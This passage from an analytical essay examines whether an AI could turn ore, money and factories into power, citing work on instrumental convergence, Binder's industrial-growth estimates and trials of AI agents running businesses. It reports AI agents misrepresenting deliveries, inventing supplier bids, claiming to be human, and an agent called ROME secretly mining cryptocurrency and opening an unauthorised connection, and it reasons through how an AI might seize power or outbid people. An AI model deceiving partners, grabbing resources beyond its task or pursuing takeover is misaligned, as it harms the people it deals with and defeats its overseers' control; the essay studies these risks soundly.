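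Binder estimates that the average grade of copper ore has fallen from roughly 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, and puts the practical floor for conventional milling and flotation near 0.2 percent. In an economy ten times the present size, Binder estimates, miners would be working rock with about 0.15 percent copper and would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of metal. Smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at around that point, according to Binder.

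So far, though, better technology has kept up with worse ore. Philibert and Arndt report that the average copper grade fell from 1.7 percent in 1930 to 0.7 percent in 2010, while the energy needed to produce a tonne of copper was about 70 gigajoules in both years. Open pits had largely replaced underground mines, and machinery had improved. The Aitik mine in northern Sweden runs efficiently on ore with only 0.25 percent copper. World copper reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023, to about a billion tonnes, even though annual production more than doubled. Reserves can grow despite mining because they include only the deposits that companies can mine at current prices with current technology. The convertible share of a stock therefore depends partly on technology, and an AI better at engineering than people could probably raise it.

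Extracting copper becomes a different problem below a concentration of about 0.1 percent, a threshold the geologist Brian Skinner called the mineralogical barrier. Skinner (1979) explains in *Earth resources* that copper in ordinary rock is too scarce to form its own minerals. Its atoms instead replace those of more abundant metals inside the crystals of common minerals such as mica. Even the finest grinding cannot free them, so a refinery would have to break down the crystals chemically.

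Nobody produces copper this way, so Skinner estimated the energy from what was known about extracting aluminium from clay. By his figures, a kilogram of copper takes the energy of about 4 kilograms of coal if the ore contains 0.7 percent copper, and 19 kilograms if it contains 0.1 percent. From mica-bearing rock with the same 0.1 percent, it takes 188 kilograms, so the barrier multiplies the energy by about ten at the same grade.

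In practice the jump would be bigger, because large bodies of common rock contain less than 0.1 percent copper. For rock with 0.01 percent, which is still richer than the average for the Earth's crust, Skinner estimated 1,866 kilograms of coal. That is nearly 100 times as much as for the poorest ore and about 450 times as much as for ore of 0.7 percent. Binder cites a jump of 100 to 1,000 times, which is consistent with Skinner's numbers if one compares actual ore with actual rock. Skinner warned that his estimate was a long extrapolation. He assumed perfect recovery and no waste rock to clear away, so the true figure would probably be higher with the methods he had in mind. A process not yet invented might need less.

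By a rough calculation, the fuel needed to extract copper from ordinary rock would cost at least twice what the metal is worth. Binder gives a cost of $11 per short ton for coal from surface mines in the Powder River Basin in the western United States, so the 1,866 tonnes of coal needed to extract one tonne of copper would cost more than $22,000. Philibert and Arndt put the price of copper at $8,000 to $11,000 a tonne. At these prices, an AI that wanted copper would not mine ordinary rock for it, even if it cared nothing for the people living on top of the rock. Copper would become more expensive if the ore ran out, but most electrical uses would switch to aluminium before granite became worth mining for copper.

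Skinner estimates that ore minerals hold at most one part in 10,000 of the scarce metals in the crust, so ordinary methods can convert only a tiny share of the planet's copper. This limit does not apply to aluminium or iron, because they make up 8 percent and nearly 6 percent of the continental crust, respectively, and both form their own minerals in common rocks. Iron ore is 30 to 65 percent iron. An AI that built mainly with steel and aluminium could keep building long after copper became scarce.

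Mining is also slow to start. Going from discovering a copper deposit to producing from it takes around 17 years, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook for critical minerals, as reported in the Mining.com article *Acid test*. If an agent paid for the mine at the start and discounted the future by a factor of 0.95 a year, the mine would have to return about 2.4 times its cost to be worth opening. But some of the delay comes from lawsuits and permits, which would not hold up an agent that nobody could stop.

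### Seven resources compared

The table below grades seven resources by how readily present-day industry could turn them into machines, or into the power and computing that machines need. Apart from the figures for factories and ore, the entries are rough judgements. A resource with a poor grade can still be useful. Copper ore, for example, is slow and expensive to convert, but nearly every electrical machine contains copper. The last row covers plants, animals and people as material, but not the land they live on, which an agent might want for other reasons.

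| Resource | Convertible share | Conversion cost | Conversion speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Nearly all, if someone is willing to sell | Low, but a very large buyer drives up prices | Seconds to pay; months or years if the goods do not exist yet |
| Electricity | Nearly all | Low, with some losses in storage and transmission | Immediate |
| Computing hardware | Most of it for other computing; very little for anything else | Low for a change of program; high for recovering the materials | Minutes for a change of program |
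| Factories | Partial; general-purpose machines more than custom ones | High; equipment fetches about 35% of book value on average | Months to years |
| Ore | About 0.25–2% of copper ore; 30–65% of iron ore | Moderate, rising as grades fall; about 70 gigajoules per tonne of copper | Fast at a working mine; around 17 years for a new copper mine |
| Common rock | Large for silicon, aluminium and iron; almost none for scarce metals | High for aluminium; prohibitive for copper | Slow, because most of the industry does not exist |
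| Living matter | Partial; mainly dry matter, as fuel or timber | Moderate; harvesting, drying and transport | Days to months to harvest; years or decades to regrow |

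## Money: what an agent could buy, and why usefulness is not yet pursuit

For anyone who can trade, money can fill much of the role that the resource argument usually gives to molecular nanotechnology, which is converting one resource into another. A farmer can sell wheat and buy copper, though no factory can turn wheat into copper. Someone who holds only money can exchange it for almost anything on sale.

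The argument is easy to restate in terms of money. An agent earns some money, buys inputs such as computing time or machinery, uses them to earn more, and repeats. Almost any final goal gives it a reason to begin, and it doesn't have to decide in advance what it will eventually buy. If its money grows by 20 percent a year, $1 million becomes about $38 million in twenty years. The process converts physical resources only in the ways ordinary firms already do.

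### Why money is general, and where that ends

The farmer's trade works because somebody else has copper and would rather have money. It changes who owns the metal but not how much of it exists, so money is far more fungible for one buyer than for all buyers together. Money's fungibility also depends on social conventions and institutions. Sellers take dollars because they expect other sellers to take them, and they ship goods on credit because a court would make the buyer pay.

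An agent rich enough to matter has to account for its own effect on prices, which a small buyer can ignore. Suppose processors start at $10,000 each and every purchase raises the price of the next one by $1. The first 1,000 processors cost about $10.5 million. The first 100,000 cost about $6 billion, six times what they would have cost at the starting price. Another unit is worth acquiring when b(n) > a + c, and a large buyer's purchases raise a. Higher prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, so this limit loosens as fast as they can build new factories.

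An agent cannot legally buy votes, court rulings or the command of an army, and some people won't sell their homes at any price. It could offer bribes, but courts don't enforce them, so an official can keep the money and do nothing.

An AI that seized power too early would also destroy most of its own wealth. A trillion dollars in the bank is useful only if other people will supply goods and services in exchange for it. The money would be worthless if the AI killed its suppliers or overthrew the governments whose courts and central banks support the dollar. Before seizing power, it would have to spend the money on enough mines, factories and power stations to reach self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems can power, repair and replace their hardware without human labour.

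### Would an agent pursue it?

Hardly anyone disputes that money would help with most goals. The main objection to the argument is that this is a long way from catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to merge:

- Some things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
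- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money and hopes to receive his salary every month, but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't give them up for a large gain. Very few people seek to control the whole world, partly, he thinks, because most find the prospect unappealing. Omohundro's chess robot does rob banks, but chess is its only goal.

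Even an agent without scruples may decide that money isn't worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it and would probably fail. He also gives the example of an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

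A small calculation shows how much depends on the time available. Suppose an AI wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can in T years and owns 100 processors. It could compute throughout, or it could spend the first year using all its processors to run a business. The business has a probability p of earning enough to double the number of processors, and otherwise earns nothing. Computing throughout gives 100 × T processor-years. Starting with the business gives 100 × (T − 1) × (1 + p) on average, which is more only if

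p > 1/(T − 1).

With ten years available, the business is worth trying if its chance of success is above 11 percent. With a hundred years, about 1 percent is enough. With two years, even certain success would only break even. Money is equally useful to the AI in all three cases, in the sense that more processors would always mean more digits.

Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that acquiring money would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because an AI's desires determine whether it minds running a business but not how many processor-hours the business takes. If those hours are few and the goal has no early deadline, most agents that care only about results would find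 the business worthwhile.

### What random goals would favour

Gallow also tests the thesis formally. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are entirely unknown. He gives every possible outcome a random score for how well it would satisfy her. No outcome has an advantage at the start, and each score is independent of the others. Given two options, such as building up a fortune and dancing the Macarena, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer either.

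With more options and later choices, some biases do appear. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. This last bias sounds like a reason to save money, because an agent that keeps its cash is in a similar position to Sia in one of Gallow's examples. She can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and their scores come from the same distribution, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she waits with a probability of 90 percent.

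But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias toward resources, or even toward survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, facing the same choice again each time she survives. Playing could give her many more choices, so the bias can favour it. A bias is also much weaker than a prediction. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to pick either.

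The weak point in Gallow's model is that each possible world is scored independently. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a thousand paperclips about equally whether or not it ran a bakery to pay for them. In Gallow's model those two worlds get unrelated scores, so Sia has no particular reason to open a bakery to pay for paperclips. Under most goals that people would recognise as goals, such worlds get related scores, and the usual argument for acquiring money applies. The strength of that argument depends on which goals AI systems actually have, and Gallow concludes that finding out will take empirical work.

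Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals, so someone who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Sharadin argues that neither of two philosophical accounts of "promoting", one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the claim that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. The word "extreme" matters because a first thousand dollars would help with most projects in any ordinary sense, but the trillionth dollar might not.

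Tarsney defends more of the thesis than Gallow does. On his account, extra money could improve an agent's position whatever its goal, if the agent gave up nothing to get it. But most real choices involve giving something up, and he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

His proof uses pairs of options like these. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving that outcome a probability of 1/4 and the rest 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with all the others prefers A, because B leaves a 1/12 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else prefers B, which gives it a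 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. A resembles buying insurance, and B resembles backing a start-up. Nobody can say which gives an investor more power without knowing something about the investor's goal.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless its other prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. The thesis may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have no hope of anything close to absolute power. Money alone mostly leaves an agent in the same position as those people, because its purchases raise prices and the things that would give it absolute power are not for sale.

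### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Concern could be justified even if few would, because one successful agent could be enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". Even if 100 agents each had only an independent 1 percent chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one would try is 63 percent. But agents with similar training are not independent, and an attempt may fail.

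A second reply is that the bank example is right but depends on Thorstad's values. He leaves the bank alone because of them, so an AI would need values that restrained it in the same way, strongly enough to outweigh whatever it stood to gain. Thorstad distinguishes two ways they could fail. An AI might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might give it a reasonable weight but value some other goal so much that enough progress on it would outweigh the harm. The second failure is easier to picture with money. If each extra million dollars is worth as much to the agent as the last, then a large enough sum would outweigh any fixed reluctance to harm people, although that sum may be more than the agent could ever earn.

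Thorstad doubts that AI systems will fail this badly. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand ordinary morality, and it counts against the older picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do over thousands of steps with money at stake.

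### AI agents in business

The best-known tests of that kind come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. Its first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had language models each run a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and wrote that it was closing the business. When fees continued after the supposed closure, it sent an emergency email about them.

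Later models did much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor test, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is its average final balance over five runs. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000. By July, according to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,181.87.

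One vending machine has a limited number of customers, which limits its profit. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, and an owner who started with $5 million could hardly make much more from the same machine. If an agent could multiply its money by 22 every year, $500 would become about $27 trillion in eight years, but to keep growing, it would need to find new businesses as its old ones reached their limits.

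*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger simulation based on sales records from real machines. Each of five models managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products. The models had to order stock three days ahead and pay for every visit to a machine. They ended all 15 runs with more money than they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan on average, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, well below the 211,000 of a conventional program that followed fixed rules for managing stock.

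Shi and colleagues found that assets grew more slowly in a late month than in an early one in 13 of the 15 runs. Poor management caused some of the slowdown. One model ordered 80 more units of a product that had recently sold nothing, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Changing conditions may also have slowed growth, and the simulation limited it by capping agents at 20 machines. The results therefore cannot show whether an AI could keep reinvesting its profits successfully. They do suggest that running an AI may cost little relative to what it can earn, because GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 1,100 simulated yuan for every dollar its developers would charge for running it.

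Agents have had more trouble with real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A year later, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. He is not a neutral judge, and the customers worked for an AI company.

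An AI-run café in Stockholm did less well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that within a month the AI manager had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. It obtained permits and advertised for staff competently, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Some of the spending was on setup, so the early loss is weak evidence of whether the café could eventually make a profit.

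The newest test gave models more freedom. In late November 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devise and start five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a same-day printer of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. Most human start-ups would also be losing money after three days, so the result is better evidence of how slowly businesses start than of how much these models could eventually earn. Andon Labs also had to supply every business with a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. An AI without a sponsor would have to get these some other way.

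In all these trials, people told the AI to make money. The AutoVend prompt instructs each model to maximise its net assets, and the Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. The trials therefore measure how well an AI can make money, but they cannot show whether an AI with some other task would seek money on its own.

The vending tests do provide some evidence about models' scruples. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. Andon Labs had also seen deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several earlier Claude models. But Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that this model joined price cartels less than its predecessors did, and that it had found none of their deception. Less than two weeks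 later, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs described the next model as a step back toward the earlier ones.

Both sides can use these results. They support Thorstad's view that an agent's values, not just the usefulness of money, determine how far it will go to get it. They also show that a model can understand honesty and still lie to a supplier when told to maximise profit. The better-behaved Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models, which is worrying if companies choose their AI managers by profit. But this is a single comparison, and the models differed in other ways. A model might also behave differently with real customers than in a simulation, especially if it recognises the simulation.

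### Mining that nobody asked for

To test whether an AI would pursue money as an instrumental goal, researchers would have to give it some other task and see whether it tried to get money anyway. The closest thing to such a test so far happened by accident, while a team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident.

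ROME learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. Its tasks involved using software tools and running code. During training, the company's security systems flagged suspicious network traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, but when it compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions, it found that ROME had started the activity itself. The agent had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its tasks included no instruction to do either, and neither was necessary to complete them.

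This case is striking because cryptocurrency mining turns computing power directly into money, without a customer or an employer. Nobody had told the agent to make a profit. The team interpreted the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of training it to use tools.

It is much less clear whether ROME was pursuing money. The mining would count as instrumental convergence in the full sense only if it were part of a plan to use the proceeds for something else. The report does not identify such a plan or show that ROME could have spent what it mined. Mining software is common on the internet, including in accounts of hacked servers, so the agent may have been reproducing a familiar pattern while exploring what its tools could do. Mining also took processors away from its own training. The incident shows that an AI can start acquiring a resource without being told to, but it gives little evidence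 about why this happened or how often it would happen.

### Outbidding people

An AI with Thorstad's scruples about robbery could still harm people by buying things. If AI-run firms became much richer than most people, they could buy or rent the land, power and food that people need, at prices those people could not match.

Suppose that a region has 100 units of farmland for rent and that people need 20 of them to feed themselves. At first people spend 50 a year on land and AI-run firms also spend 50, so the rent is 1 per unit and each group gets 50 units. If people spend H and firms spend A, people get

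100 × H / (H + A).

Suppose the firms' spending doubles every year while people's stays the same. After two years the firms spend 200, the rent is 2.5, and people can afford exactly 20 units. After three years the firms spend 400, the rent is 4.5, and people can afford only 11. In practice, hungry people would cut their other spending first, which would delay the shortage. Nobody in this example has broken a law, and the firms may only have built warehouses on the fields.

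Something similar has happened without AI. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had more food available during the famine of 1943, in which millions died, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and rural labourers' wages had not kept up. Other scholars think Sen underestimated the food shortage, but his general point that people can starve near food because others can pay more for it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

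In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered what could happen if machines can do human work and their numbers can grow quickly. Wages may fall while machines and people compete for inputs that are hard to increase, such as land. People who live only on their wages could lose that competition.

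Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry beyond prices in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, who could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever plans a takeover. On this account, many firms each seeking an ordinary profit could together cause a catastrophe, without any agent pursuing power to an extreme degree.

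Ownership can protect people from rising rents. Someone who owns enough farmland can go on farming it whatever the rent, and a landlord gets richer as rents rise. AI-run firms have owners too. If ordinary people hold the shares, they receive the profits, so the firms' growth raises their incomes along with the rent. The danger is greatest for people who own nothing, and when the firms answer to no human owner in practice.

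Ownership may not be enough if people spend their returns and AI-run firms reinvest theirs. Suppose both start with equal capital earning 30 percent a year, and people spend half of what they earn. After ten years, people are four times as rich but have only 29 percent as much capital as the firms. They could probably afford far more of the goods that factories can make more of, but the firms could increasingly outbid them for land.

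Transfers would deal with this more directly. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that redistribution could in principle leave everyone better off. In the farmland example, suppose the government takes 20 percent of the money the firms would have spent on land and gives it to people, who spend it on land. People then get 100 × (H + 0.2 × A) / (H + A) units, which never falls below 20, however rich the firms become.

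The tax is politically difficult because a government has to be willing to collect it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive to citizens as they depend less on them. Rich firms could also pay for lobbying against it. But as long as those firms rely on courts to enforce their contracts, the courts can also make them pay the tax, so people would have the best chance of securing it before the firms could manage without the courts.

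## Industrial capacity: how fast factories could multiply and be retooled

An AI with plenty of money could buy every machine on sale, but it would have to wait for factories to make more. Molecular nanotechnology seems dangerous partly because a desktop factory might copy itself in about three hours. Ordinary industry can also copy itself: machine tools cut the parts for new machine tools, mines supply the metal, and builders put up the sheds. At present this takes people at nearly every step. If robots and AI replaced them, the world's factories, mines and power stations could together build more of themselves without any new physics. The resource argument then depends on how long this copying would take.

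### One product, then two

Imagine an economy with a single product that serves as both raw material and equipment. Let X be its yearly output, a the inputs it uses up per unit of output, b the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Inputs take aX. The capital stock is bX, so replacing worn-out capital takes dbX. If the economy reinvests everything else and grows at rate g, new capital takes gbX. These uses must add up to the whole output:

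X = aX + dbX + gbX,

which gives

g = (1 − a)/b − d.

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests all its output. With illustrative values of a = 0.5, b = 0.75 and d = 0.05, g is about 0.62 a year, and output doubles in about 1.1 years with continuous compounding.

The rate depends heavily on b. Running the same plant for twice as many hours halves the capital needed per unit of output, which raises g to 1.28 and cuts the doubling time to six and a half months. If production needed twice as much capital instead, doubling would take almost two and a half years.

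When an economy makes more than one product, its growth also depends on how it divides its machines among them. Suppose that five machines in a machine works can turn five tonnes of steel into ten new machines a year, and that each tonne of yearly steel output takes two machines in a steelworks. Making ten machines a year then takes five machines in the machine works and ten in the steelworks. If nothing wears out, the economy can grow at 10/15, or 0.67 a year, but only if it keeps two machines in steelworks for every one in machine works. An economy with 90 machines in steelworks and ten in machine works would make far more steel than it could use, and would at first add only 20 machines a year to its stock of 100. If it sent every new machine to the machine works, it would reach the right proportions in about nine months and could then grow at the full 0.67 a year.

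Real economies make millions of products. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables to keep track of them. Each table has a row and a column for every industry, and each entry shows how much one industry buys from another, such as the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government still compiles such tables, along with others that list each industry's equipment and buildings. Together they provide values of a and b for every pair of industries, which von Neumann's method uses to calculate the fastest growth rate and the proportions needed to sustain it.

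### Binder's estimates

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), did this calculation for 398 sectors of the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in May 2026. He assumed that machines could do all human work but that technology otherwise stayed the same. With free labour and plants running as they do today, he found a growth rate of 0.61 a year. He then added several costs, one at a time. In the table below, "emergency use" means that every plant runs day and night, as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

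| Costs included so far | Growth per year, plants used as today | Growth per year, emergency use | Growth per year, no downtime at all | Doubling time, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy that need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
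| Delays in construction and installation | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Replacing workers costs little. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, the robot would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing labour took ten times as much computing power, growth under emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. A tenfold increase may be too mild a test for computing power, because Binder relies on an estimate of how much is needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. However, AI systems already do many tasks with much less computing power than they would need to match a brain.

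In the mining correction, worsening ore grades matter much less than oil and gas. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of roughly 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. The economy could not grow fivefold on oil, so it would have to switch to other energy sources. Giving up fossil fuels altogether would mean building large numbers of reactors, or solar panels and batteries. At the costs expected for 2030, Binder puts growth at 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. These figures leave out construction delays, so they should be compared with 0.79, which also leaves them out, rather than 0.59. With delays included, an all-electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

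Construction delays tie up capital that could otherwise be producing more capital. In the one-product example, if all new capital took six months to enter service, growth would fall from 0.62 to 0.48. A two-year wait would reduce it to 0.31. Quadrupling the delay therefore cuts growth by only about a third, because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials throughout construction, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, so a year is within reach of present practice.

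The last correction lowers growth to 0.32, using a standard economic model of how people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. This correction applies to an economy run for people. An AI that controlled the economy and did not care about human consumption could reinvest everything, so 0.59 is the more relevant figure for the resource argument.

Binder also ran a coarser version for 18 wealthy countries, assuming free labour. After excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers distorted, he found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The result therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of American industry. All these estimates have the weakness of treating each sector as a single product. "Machinery" covers everything from lathes to the equipment that makes computer chips, and if factories could not multiply one essential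 machine as fast as the rest, that machine would limit the growth of the whole economy.

Even so, ordinary industry could grow enormously within a human lifetime without nanotechnology. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, it would take 47 years to grow from one kilogram to a billion tonnes, which Drexler's factory might do in five days. But industry would start from the factories that already exist, and with enough energy and land, these would multiply a thousandfold in ten doublings, or about twelve years.

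### Retooling today's economy

Those rates apply only to an economy that already makes everything in the right proportions, and no present economy does. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction accounts for about 20 percent of output and machinery for 17 percent, compared with 5 percent and 1 percent in the United States today. The United States makes far too few machines to grow at full speed, much as the two-product economy did when it had 90 machines in its steelworks.

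To estimate how long the change would take, Binder modelled the US economy as 71 sectors, with a planner choosing where to invest while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and primary metals doubled within months, because so little of either is needed today and other industries could supply the materials for more. Electricity was the slowest of the important sectors to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Electricity output took 2.4 years to double in the most favourable case, with emergency use and no delays, and about four years with realistic delays. Binder expects the next doubling to take only another two years.

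The planner could also tear down homes, shops and offices and reuse their parts, but this saved a few months at most, even when Binder made very generous assumptions about how much of their value it could recover. Most existing capital was already making things people needed, and most of the rest was housing, which is of little use for building factories.

This result implies that an AI trying to expand as fast as possible with ordinary machinery would gain very little by dismantling suburbs for their materials. But the planner had to maintain people's consumption, and an AI that was indifferent to people would not. It could leave the houses standing, cut off their electricity and use the power in its factories the same day. Since electricity is the slowest sector to expand, this would help the AI much more than the materials from the houses.

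Growth could also begin without everyone taking part. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent a year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. The difference is this small because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

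### From cars to tanks

The American car industry's conversion during the Second World War shows how fast factories can change what they make. In 1937 the industry made 4.7 million cars, while the country's aircraft makers produced 3,100 planes. The last civilian car left the production line on 10 February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Car manufacturers went on to make more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). American factories built 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943, so production doubled about every five and a half months.

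The whole economy grew much more slowly. Gropman reports that national output rose by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, even with more than seven million unemployed people finding work. Tank production could double so quickly because it started from almost nothing and could draw steel, workers and factory space from the rest of the economy. Machinery in Binder's model grows quickly at first for the same reason.

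The share of existing equipment that car plants could reuse for war production varied widely. Geschelin (1942), in *CONVERSION for WAR*, described plants that were switching with virtually no new machine tools, even though a connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. By contrast, when Ford began building Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools could do only a tenth of the job, and it had to make the tools for the rest.

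Converting existing factories also fell far short of what the war required, so the United States built new ones. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and the floor space of aircraft factories grew from 13 million to 167 million square feet by 1943. An AI with ordinary technology would likewise have to reuse what it could and build the rest.

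Most of the US mobilisation for the Second World War took slightly less than two years. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) calculates that barely 5 percent of defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Pearl Harbor. Mobilisation peaked in November 1943. The rush was wasteful. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that manufacturing output from a given amount of labour and capital fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, or by nearly a fifth in total, mainly because of sudden changes in what factories had to make. Wartime productivity is hard to measure because the government set many prices and there was no ordinary market for weapons such as bombers, but there is plenty of other evidence of shortages, hoarding and stoppages.

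An AI might avoid some of this waste. Gropman describes officials who had locomotive plants build tanks when the army needed locomotives more, and new factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials. A planner with better information could have prevented both mistakes, but it would still have had to wait for the new tools.

### Faster growth before nanotechnology

Binder holds technology fixed, but factories usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, includes this effect and describes three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers through phones and headsets how to do each job better. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories. Nanotechnology arrives only in the third, after larger machines have approached the limits of how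 fast they can build.

Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. This looks too high. The best firms are probably ahead partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the estimate may count some gains twice. Extra workers also need machines, and most factories don't have enough idle ones to raise output tenfold.

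They estimate that robots in the second stage would at first double in about a year, although an appendix to the same note says "a few years". In one calculation, they divide the $5.4 trillion of capital in US manufacturing by the $2.6 trillion of value it adds each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this because automated factories could run at night and AI could manage them better. The result is close to Binder's, but they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method, so the two estimates are not independent.

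Industrial growth could accelerate as production expands. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times, and if robots become half as expensive to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Industry would then be 512 times its original size after five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant doubling time.

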